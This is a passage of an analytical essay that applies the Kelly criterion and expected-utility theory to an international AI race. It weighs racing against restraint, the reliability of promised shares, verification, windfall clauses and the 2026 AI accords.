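Breiman also worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a given target in a fixed number of coin tosses. Kelly's strategy is nearly as good when there are many tosses, but it can be useless when there is only one. Someone who has to double their money in one bet has a 60% chance if they stake everything and no chance if they stake the 20% that Kelly's strategy recommends. A government that regards anything short of victory as defeat faces the same problem in a single decisive race.

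### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer. But he denied that this makes the strategy best for people whose utility isn't logarithmic, however many bets they make. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1979, he again conceded that the Kelly bettor would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

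At gamma = 2, where utility is −1/c, staking 20% on one of the 60% bets gives an average utility of −(0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8) = −1, the same as not betting. The average stays at −1 however many bets the gambler makes, so they gain nothing from the Kelly strategy, even though it will almost certainly make them rich in the long run. Staking 10% is better for them, and over 100 bets it is worth as much as a sure 2.8-fold rise in wealth.

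Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why the law of large numbers doesn't help. Over a long sequence of bets, a CRRA investor's expected utility comes to depend on a single share of wins, which is usually not the likely one. For the gambler with gamma = 2 who stakes 20%, that share is 50% instead of 60%. The chance of winning only half of 1,000 bets is less than one in a billion, but it would leave the gambler with about a billionth of their starting wealth, which at gamma = 2 is bad enough to cancel all the likely gains. When gamma is below 1, expected utility depends on unlikely good luck instead. A gambler with gamma = 0.5 should stake 38%, even though typical wealth hardly grows at that stake.

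Samuelson is right that the theorems can't tell people what to value. But his objection looks strongest for outcomes that leave people with a tiny fraction of their wealth, where gamma = 2 is least believable, since few people's choices reveal how they rank a billionth of their wealth against a hundred-millionth. Excluding those outcomes doesn't make the Kelly strategy optimal. Samuelson also considered utility that has an upper limit and a finite value at zero wealth. For such utility, no fixed betting fraction is optimal, and the best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's when the gambler is poor and less when they are rich.

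William Ziemba, who advises investors on Kelly betting, mostly agrees. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016), he concedes that the strategy maximises only log utility and can fail badly over any finite period. He simulated 1,000 runs of 700 bets, with each bet returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. A Kelly bettor who started with $1,000 ended the worst run with $18. A bettor who staked half as much ended their worst run with $145, but finished with more than 100 times the starting wealth in only one run, compared with 166 runs for full Kelly. Ross (1999) points out that calling Kelly's strategy the only rational one in effect calls every other utility function irrational.

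### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify the logarithm without appealing to anyone's tastes. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people at one moment. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters considers a coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players rises by 5% per toss. But a single player who keeps playing typically loses about 5% per toss, because a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Peters argues that people should care about the growth of their own wealth over time, and that economists were wrong to average over possible worlds instead.

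His earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, shows that maximising this growth is equivalent to using Bernoulli's logarithm when gains multiply. It also objects that a free choice of utility function can justify reckless behaviour. When gains add up instead, as they do for Kelly's gambler with a dollar a week, maximising average wealth gives the fastest growth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) tested whether people adjust in this way, and reports that its subjects behaved roughly as if they had log utility when gains multiplied and close to linear utility when gains added up.

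Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, which can describe wealth after one toss or after a thousand. An expected-utility maximiser with log utility would refuse Peters's coin toss without needing any theory of time averages.

Their reply is decisive for a single race, which has no time average. Its growth rate depends on whether the party imagines repeating the race with gains that multiply or gains that add. In the running example, the party tolerates a 10% probability of losing if gains multiply and 50% if they add. A defender of Peters could treat the race as one step in the long growth of a nation's wealth. That would be a good argument for a trade deal or a dam, but a nation that dies or is subjugated may have no later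 steps to average over.

### The conditions in an AI race

The experiment also leaves open whether one should follow the Kelly criterion in a race, because people can follow a rule in a laboratory without having a reason to follow it elsewhere. The answer depends on whether a race resembles the games for which Kelly and Breiman proved their results.

A race for decisive dominance happens once, because the winner has no rival left to race against and a conquered party may never get another chance. A party with a 60% chance of winning therefore can't race repeatedly and win about 60% of the time. Kelly wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. A party in an AI race likewise has to decide how it values being conquered compared with winning.

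Kelly's gambler also keeps 80% of their wealth out of each bet. A state that spends a fifth of its budget on AI could still lose everything else to a victorious rival or an uncontrolled system. If the only options are to stake everything or nothing on the 60% bet, the Kelly choice is to stake nothing when a loser keeps nothing, and everything when a loser keeps more than about 35% of its wealth.

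The size of the stake can also change the odds. Ziemba notes that no simple formula works when an investor's own bets move the returns. Suppose the chance of winning is 60% at a stake of 20%. If each additional ten points of stake lower that chance by 2.5 points, the best stake falls to about 15%. If they raise it by 2.5 points instead, the best stake rises to about 65%. Extra effort in an AI race probably both raises and lowers a party's chance of winning, since it makes the party more likely to finish first and its system more likely to fail.

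Finally, death does not correspond to any level of wealth. Treating it as zero wealth would rule out every gamble with a chance of extinction, as the ruin argument does, so the criterion needs a finite utility for death, such as Jones's constant b. Growth rates do not determine how large b should be.

In a one-off race, the Kelly criterion reduces to comparing expected logarithms, which is expected utility with gamma = 1. Log utility may still be a reasonable choice, but a party has to justify it using the conflicting evidence about gamma, because the theorems about long-run growth give no extra reason to prefer gamma = 1.

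### Successive AI systems as repeated gambles

Kelly's analysis becomes more useful if nobody wins decisively and developers keep building more powerful systems. Suppose each generation carries a 5% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving twenty generations is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A developer who looks at one generation at a time sees only a 5% risk and may accept it twenty times. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) makes the same point about society as a whole, which can make ruin certain by repeatedly applying a rule that looks acceptable for a single decision.

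Long-run survival requires the risk to fall. If it starts at 5% and halves with each generation, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all of them. If it falls by only a tenth each time, the chance is 60%. harsimony writes that the risk must fall exponentially for the total risk to be finite, but a somewhat slower decline would also be enough.

These figures treat the risk as known. If the risk is either zero in every generation or 10% in every generation, and both are equally likely, the risk of the next system is still 5%, but the chance of surviving twenty generations is 56%. Each success makes the lower risk more likely, so a string of successes is some evidence of safety, but only for later systems that resemble the earlier ones.

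How many generations a party should accept depends on gamma, as before. Suppose each generation doubles consumption, extinction reduces utility by 6 units from its level at today's consumption, and the party can stop after any generation. With log utility, it should stop after eleven generations, having taken a total extinction risk of 43%. At gamma = 2, it should stop after one. If it cares only about average consumption, it should never stop, because each generation multiplies that average by 1.9.

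Some people expect repeated risks to average out. *Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) describes a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but was willing to accept 100 such tosses. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent if the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the 100. Ross later argued that accepting a sequence of good bets is often consistent with expected utility, because people who refuse one bet now may accept it when they are richer. That reason doesn't apply to extinction risks if gamma is 1 or more. Each doubling then adds no more utility than the one before, while a richer party has more to lose, so wealth should make it less willing to continue. At gamma = 0.5, each doubling adds more utility than the last, and a party facing a 5% risk per generation should never stop.

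### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the opposite view in January 2022. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats, including that people might have settled the second planet anyway, but he agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. When Cowen said that this would end in "nonexistence", he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. (He has since been sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, according to Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*.)

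Each round raises the average number of Earths by 2%. After twenty rounds, the average is about 1.5 Earths, which combines a 1.4 in a million chance of having a million Earths with a near certainty of having none. The Kelly stake for a bet with these odds would be 2%, but nobody can stake 2% of the world's existence, so the criterion would rule out playing.

Bankman-Fried had just said that he felt "very strongly" that social welfare calls for risk neutrality. For any fixed number of rounds, his answer follows from that premise. Kelly's theorems don't contradict it, since Kelly also found that staking everything maximises average wealth. But if there is no last round, a risk-neutral player has no best plan, because playing forever leaves nothing with probability one, yet stopping after any given round is worse on average than stopping one round later. In the same interview, Bankman-Fried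 admitted that expected-value reasoning goes wrong when the numbers become infinite.

Concave utility of consumption doesn't refute him either, because a second Earth adds more people at the same standard of living instead of making the same people richer. To refuse the game on similar grounds, a party would have to believe that additional people matter less when many already exist. harsimony tries this by replacing population in Jones's model with its logarithm. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52% in the version that counts everyone equally, 36% in the logarithmic version, and 8% in a more sharply curved version.

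harsimony presents the logarithmic version as the Kelly criterion for population, but a true Kelly rule would accept no risk of extinction, because the logarithm of zero people is minus infinity. The model can accept 36% only because it gives extinction a utility of zero. It also sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero too, so the part of the function that concerns population treats a stable world of today's size as no better than an empty one. The 36% therefore deserves little weight.

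### When the odds are wrong

The Kelly criterion is very sensitive to errors in the probability of winning, which harsimony suggests may be why it leads to such risky investments. A gambler who believes the chance is 60% stakes 20% of their wealth. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and wealth typically doesn't grow with a 20% stake. If the true chance is 52%, the 20% stake shrinks wealth by about 1.2% per bet. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes a much more cautious criterion, which divides the average growth rate by its variability. For the 60% bet, it recommends staking nothing.

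Overconfidence is a particular danger in a race because the rivals' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. In the running example, a party with log utility needs to be at least 90% sure of winning before it races for the thousandfold prize instead of taking the share, and two rivals can't both be right to be that confident.

Investors often guard against misjudged odds by staking half the Kelly amount, which under standard assumptions about returns is the best choice for someone with gamma = 2. Adopting gamma = 2 in the race for the same reason would cut the tolerated loss probability from 10% to 0.1%. That reduction is far larger than a safety margin for misjudged odds requires, and it would also make the party much less willing to take risks whose odds it knows well. A party that suspects it is overconfident should lower its estimate of its chance of winning and keep the utility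 function it believes in.

### Partial stakes and hedges

Samuelson thought his colleague had a sound instinct but should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1, instead of 100 tosses at $200 against $100. Splitting a risk into small independent pieces makes it safer, while adding more risks of the same size doesn't. A limited release of an AI system splits the risk in this way only if a failure in one place can't spread to the others.

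Rivals can also hedge by holding claims on each other's winnings. Suppose two evenly matched parties race for 1,000 times present consumption, and the loser stays at present consumption. The race is worth the same as a guaranteed 32 times present consumption under log utility, or 2 times at gamma = 2. If each party holds a claim to 10% of the other's winnings, the winner gets 900 times present consumption and the loser 100 times, which raises the race's value to 300 times under log utility and 180 times at gamma = 2. Even a 1% claim raises it to about 99 and 20 times, respectively. Hedging makes losing less bad, so it also gives both sides less reason to cut corners on safety, but it can't protect anyone from a catastrophe that kills them all.

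A small country that can't win the race could still invest in both superpowers' AI industries. When bookmakers take no cut, the Kelly strategy is to divide all the money among the possible winners in proportion to their chances, whatever the odds. If one superpower has a 70% chance of winning, a country with log utility should put 70% of its investment there and 30% with the other. If gamma is 2 and each investment doubles if its side wins but becomes worthless otherwise, the split should be closer to 60 and 40. Both splits assume that the winner will keep paying foreign shareholders even when it is strong enough to refuse.

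## What restraint yields when the promised share is not delivered

A party that holds back in an AI race in return for a promised share has to trust the winner to keep paying, just as a foreign shareholder does. Restraint is therefore also a gamble, and the party has to compare it with the gamble of racing.

### The floor of each course

If holding back removed all risk of catastrophe, the worst outcome of restraint would be subordination, which follows if the other side breaks its promise. Racing can end in either subordination or catastrophe, so its worst outcome is at least as bad, as long as defeat after restraint is no worse than defeat in a race. A party that looks only at the worst case would then have no reason to race.

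The worst outcome under restraint may be worse than the worst outcome under racing, because a party that stopped early may have fewer engineers, chips and weapons to bargain with than one that raced and lost. The two worst outcomes can also be equal. If the rival might cause a catastrophe on its own, extinction is possible whether or not the party races, so the party has to consider how likely the outcomes are under each choice.

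### How often the promise may fail

Write q for the probability that the promise fails, and w for the probability that the party wins a race that doesn't end in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is r if the party races and r′ if it holds back. The expected utilities are

EU(race) = (1 − r) × [w × u(win) + (1 − w) × u(lose)] + r × u(catastrophe)

EU(restraint) = (1 − r′) × [(1 − q) × u(share) + q × u(lose)] + r′ × u(catastrophe)

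If the catastrophe is extinction, with a utility of zero, the two are equal when

q* = [u(share) − EU(race) / (1 − r′)] / [u(share) − u(lose)]

This is the break-even failure probability. Restraint is the better choice as long as the promise fails less often than q*.

In the running example, the prize is 1,000 and the share is 500. Suppose that gamma is 2, a loser keeps a fifth of present consumption, and racing carries a 15% risk of extinction while restraint carries none. Winning and receiving the share then each have a utility of almost exactly 7, and losing has a utility of 2. At even odds of winning, racing has an expected utility of 3.8, so restraint is better as long as the promise fails less than about 63% of the time. At a 90% chance of winning, racing has an expected utility of 5.5, and the limit falls to about 29%.

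At even odds, racing ends in defeat 42.5% of the time and in extinction 15% of the time. Extinction is a loss of 7 units of utility and defeat a loss of 5, so the extinction risk is as bad as another 21 points of defeat. Restraint is therefore better than racing if the promise fails less than 63.5% of the time. With a 90% chance of winning, defeat accounts for only 8.5 points of the failure rate worth accepting, and the extinction risk accounts for the rest. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning should hold back unless the promise is about 97% certain to fail.

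The table shows how the limit changes with the loser's fate.

| Loser's consumption (today = 1) | Gamma 2, even odds | Gamma 2, 90% chance of winning | Log utility, even odds | Log utility, 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always hold back | always hold back | 67% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 61% | 65% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 29% | 62% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 19% | 61% | 24% |

At gamma = 2, a party that would keep today's consumption if the other side broke its promise should hold back even if it knows this will happen. For that party, even certain victory would justify at most a 14% risk of extinction. The row for 0.5 also describes subjugation at today's income, which survey respondents valued at about 5. The lower rows are less reliable because gamma = 2 exaggerates how bad poverty is. Under log utility, the limits on acceptable risk depend mainly on the chance of winning and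 hardly at all on the loser's consumption.

### When restraint carries its own risk

The next table adds the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe while the party holds back. As before, the loser has a fifth of present consumption, gamma is 2, and the risk from racing is 15%.

| Catastrophe risk under restraint | Highest failure rate, even odds | Highest failure rate, 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
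| 0% | 63% | 29% |
| 5% | 59% | 24% |
| 10% | 55% | 17% |
| 15% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, restraint no longer protects anyone from extinction, so it is worthwhile for a party only if the promise fails no more often than the party would lose a race. The acceptable failure rate falls most for a party that expects to win, because fear of extinction was its main reason to hold back.

The two dangers can also occur together if the rival breaks its promise by racing in secret, which brings the 15% risk of extinction. This lowers the limits only slightly, to 60% and 28%, because extinction is not much worse for a loser than being left with a fifth of present consumption. For a loser who would otherwise keep half, the limit at even odds falls from 95% to 69%. A party therefore needs to know both how likely the promise is to fail and in what way.

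### Why promises fail

The political scientist James Fearon described the central difficulty in 1995 as a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still not reach one, because one of them will later be stronger and nothing will then make it keep its promises. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power are especially likely to prevent bargains. An AI race could bring a larger and faster shift than any in the past. The leader needs the laggard's restraint only while the laggard could still catch up, but the laggard is due its promised share only after that.

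At gamma = 2, sharing barely lowers a very rich winner's utility, so greed alone doesn't explain why it would refuse to share. Fear is a better explanation, because a loser with half the world's resources could build a rival system, and a winner that wants to stay dominant can't allow that.

A party with gamma = 2 should therefore accept a much smaller share if the winner is more likely to deliver it. If the share were 10 times present consumption, only 1% of the prize, the limit at even odds of delivery would still be about 63%. With log utility, the same cut lowers the limit from 62% to 24%, and a party with a 90% chance of winning should race even if the small share were certain to be delivered.

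Cheating may also go undetected. A state can train a model in an unregistered data centre, or delay announcing a discovery it had promised to share, and its partner may learn of this too late to respond.

A later government may also break the promise. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and withdrew from it in 2002. If each change of government carried a 10% chance that the new leaders would break the promise, it would survive four changes 66% of the time and ten changes 35% of the time. A late failure would harm the loser less than an early one, because the loser would have received payments until then.

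In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it isn't clear that keeping them would have protected it.

### Sharing the prize

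One group of remedies makes victory less valuable, so that nobody needs to hurry. In Tan's model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters nobody, and the follower's share of the prize has to do the work instead. With r as the risk, D as each side's loss in a catastrophe and I as the cost of deploying, he finds that the leader waits as long as a planner would want if the follower's share is at least

S* = rD / (I + 2rD)

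The same share eliminates the suicide region, in which a party deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If deploying costs 10, the risk of catastrophe is 15% and a catastrophe costs each side 100, the follower must receive 37.5% of the prize. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the follower must receive 48%. The required share is always below half, because at an even split the leader gains nothing by going first and still bears the cost of deploying.

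Tan assumes that the winner delivers the promised share. His players are risk-neutral, so if a promised half has a probability q of not being delivered, they treat it as a share of (1 − q)/2. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the leader goes back to deploying too early once q exceeds 25%. If the loss is 1,000, the limit is 3%, so a worse catastrophe requires a more reliable promise. Tan recommends setting the share above S* because nobody can observe the true risk or the true loss, but when the loss is 1,000, even a promise of half leaves very little room for doubt about delivery.

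Concave utility makes a small share much more effective. Suppose again that a loser without a share keeps a fifth of present consumption. Promising the loser 1% of the prize then cuts the utility gain from winning rather than losing by 98% at gamma = 2, and by 46% with log utility. But at gamma = 2, a 20% chance that the winner won't pay restores about a fifth of the original incentive to win. Making payment more certain therefore reduces that incentive far more than promising a larger share.

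A windfall clause is a similar pledge for companies. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers commit to donating a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers the enmity that drives firms to cut safety.

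In the two-team race with µ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and full information, the disaster risk was 23%. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (an enmity of 0.2 towards the donations), Bova and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 13%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, since the extra safety is worth more than the money given away. Firms gain most from the pledge when the race is most dangerous. If it takes effect only once every competitor has signed, no firm has to give up part of the prize alone.

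Bova and colleagues also argue that the pledge is credible, because firms usually still prefer the clause to having none after they learn who is ahead. That argument applies only until someone wins. The winner must then decide whether to pay the promised share. In the example, it keeps 0.9 if it pays and 1 if it refuses, and its choice no longer affects safety. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and that a leader will want to weaken a strong clause it signed early.

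If both firms think the winner is as likely to refuse as to pay, the clause still lowers the disaster risk from 23% to 18%. But the money goes to charities, and the clause doesn't give a defeated state any claim on the winner or protect its sovereignty.

### Paying in knowledge

Another remedy is for the leader to deliver the share before the race ends, in a form it can't take back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader and a laggard researching towards a breakthrough that gives one of them lasting superiority. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides.

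In the pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. Accidents also become rarer, because only one side is testing new technology. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing.

Payments work less well than shared knowledge in many of the cases studied. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out but keeps its knowledge to itself, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. The leader, foreseeing that, will stop paying even earlier, and the agreement unravels back to the beginning. Paying everything at once also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for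 its threat to race to matter.

When the stakes are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race, and a leader three ahead prefers not to share. When they cut the penalty for losing to a quarter of its original size, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

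The pact can hold despite some cheating. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer to comply when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers, but the deal will collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to hand over.

A party promised a share of the final prize is vulnerable at the last step, when the leader doesn't share the winning discovery and the laggard lives with the losing outcome in every later period. The pact makes the interim payments credible but doesn't change the final outcome. It still helps the laggard, which keeps everything it has learned and so is better off after losing. If that knowledge raised the loser's consumption from a fifth of the present level to the full present level, a party with gamma = 2 should hold back regardless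 of whether it expected the leader to keep the final promise.

Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty without that exchange, then added it after other states, some of them close to having a bomb, objected. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The evidence on why the others have not is mixed. Some studies find that civilian assistance makes states more likely to seek weapons, and alliances with nuclear powers gave many states another reason not to build them.

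### Verification and enforceable rules

Verification makes secret cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't stop a winner from openly refusing to share. Suppose a party with a 90% chance of winning faces a 20% chance of secret cheating and an independent 20% chance that the winner will later openly refuse to share. The chance that the promise fails is then 36%, which is above the 29% limit. If inspections cut the first risk to 5%, the chance of failure falls to 24%, and the party should hold back.

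Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, inspections could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system at once. He therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the laggard, so that it has less reason to rush at the last minute.

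The tamper-resistant AI chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could also hold a future winner to its promise to share. A leader could place a copy of its model on the other side's chips. The recipient could use the copy privately but not extract it, and the leader couldn't take it back. Or each bloc could hold the power to withhold the operating licences that the other's AI chips need, which would give the winner a reason to keep its word.

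Such guarantees are easiest to get early. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other states' sovereignty, for example by not building weapons that defeat nuclear deterrents. But by the time someone invents a weapon the agreement doesn't cover, the laggard may be too weak to insist on a new rule. They therefore expect laggards to press for a balance of power while they still have some military and economic leverage.

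Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state would benefit from cheating. If the state values winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and a renewed race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it benefits only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. They admit that their model unrealistically makes losing as bad as catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 on a scale where the agreement is worth 1, the threshold falls to 68%. An agreement is stable if inspectors catch cheats before they can gain that much of an advantage.

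If the chips are designed only to report what they are doing, both sides can abandon the agreement at once, so a cheat gains little, but the agreement can collapse within days into an unrestricted race. Chips that enforce the rules prevent a sudden exit, but a state that secretly unlocked its own chips would face a rival whose chips were still locked.

Inspection also works better against large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed testing of about one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of detecting a single compromised device, which may be enough to steal a powerful model.

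### Keeping a fallback

A party can also prepare for a broken promise by keeping its researchers, chips and defences in good enough condition to resume work. This makes betrayal less attractive to the other side and less harmful if it happens.

In the running example at gamma = 2, suppose a fallback lets a betrayed party keep half of its present consumption, while a party that races and loses keeps a fifth. A party with a 90% chance of winning can then accept a 74% chance that the promise fails, up from 29% without the fallback. At even odds of winning, it should hold back however unreliable the promise is. With log utility, the fallback raises the acceptable chance of failure only from 25% to 28% for a party with a 90% chance of winning, so the fallback's main benefit in that case is to make betrayal less likely.

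Keeping a fallback ready looks like preparation for racing and may prompt the rival to prepare too. If this raised the risk of catastrophe under restraint from zero to 5%, the limit would fall from 74% to 59%, which is still twice what the party could accept without a fallback. The balance changes if the fallback is itself a frontier AI programme, because keeping it ready would then amount to racing.

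### The promises of 2026

Recent promises about AI mostly concern caution, and none guarantees a rival a share of the prize, but they give some evidence of how long such commitments last. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

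The change closely fits the theory of commitment. Anthropic had made the pledge alone, with no rival bound by it and nobody to penalise a breach, and it became harder to keep as competition grew. An unconditional promise gives weak assurance if the company can rewrite it, but the new version may be more believable because it requires less of the company. Later in the year, the company also delayed training its next model, so dropping the pledge didn't end all restraint.

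The White House accord of September 2026 has more signatories but binds them just as weakly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

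The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that January date, the companies also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing these controls, so they may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but because the accord is voluntary, the main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment.

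Between states, the most relevant promise is the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. Both describe talks about risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, though Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

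On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and notes that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, and shared testing methods are a modest version of Stafford and Trager's exchange of knowledge, but neither would reveal a secret training run.

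The dialogue also offers no share, so the most either country could now gain from restraint is the other's restraint and life as it is, which is a weaker reason to hold back. In the example with gamma = 2 and a loser at a fifth of present consumption, the tolerated failure rate falls from 63% to 54% at even odds and from 29% to 12% for a party with a 90% chance of winning. With log utility, the party should race in both cases, even if it were certain that its rival would keep its word.
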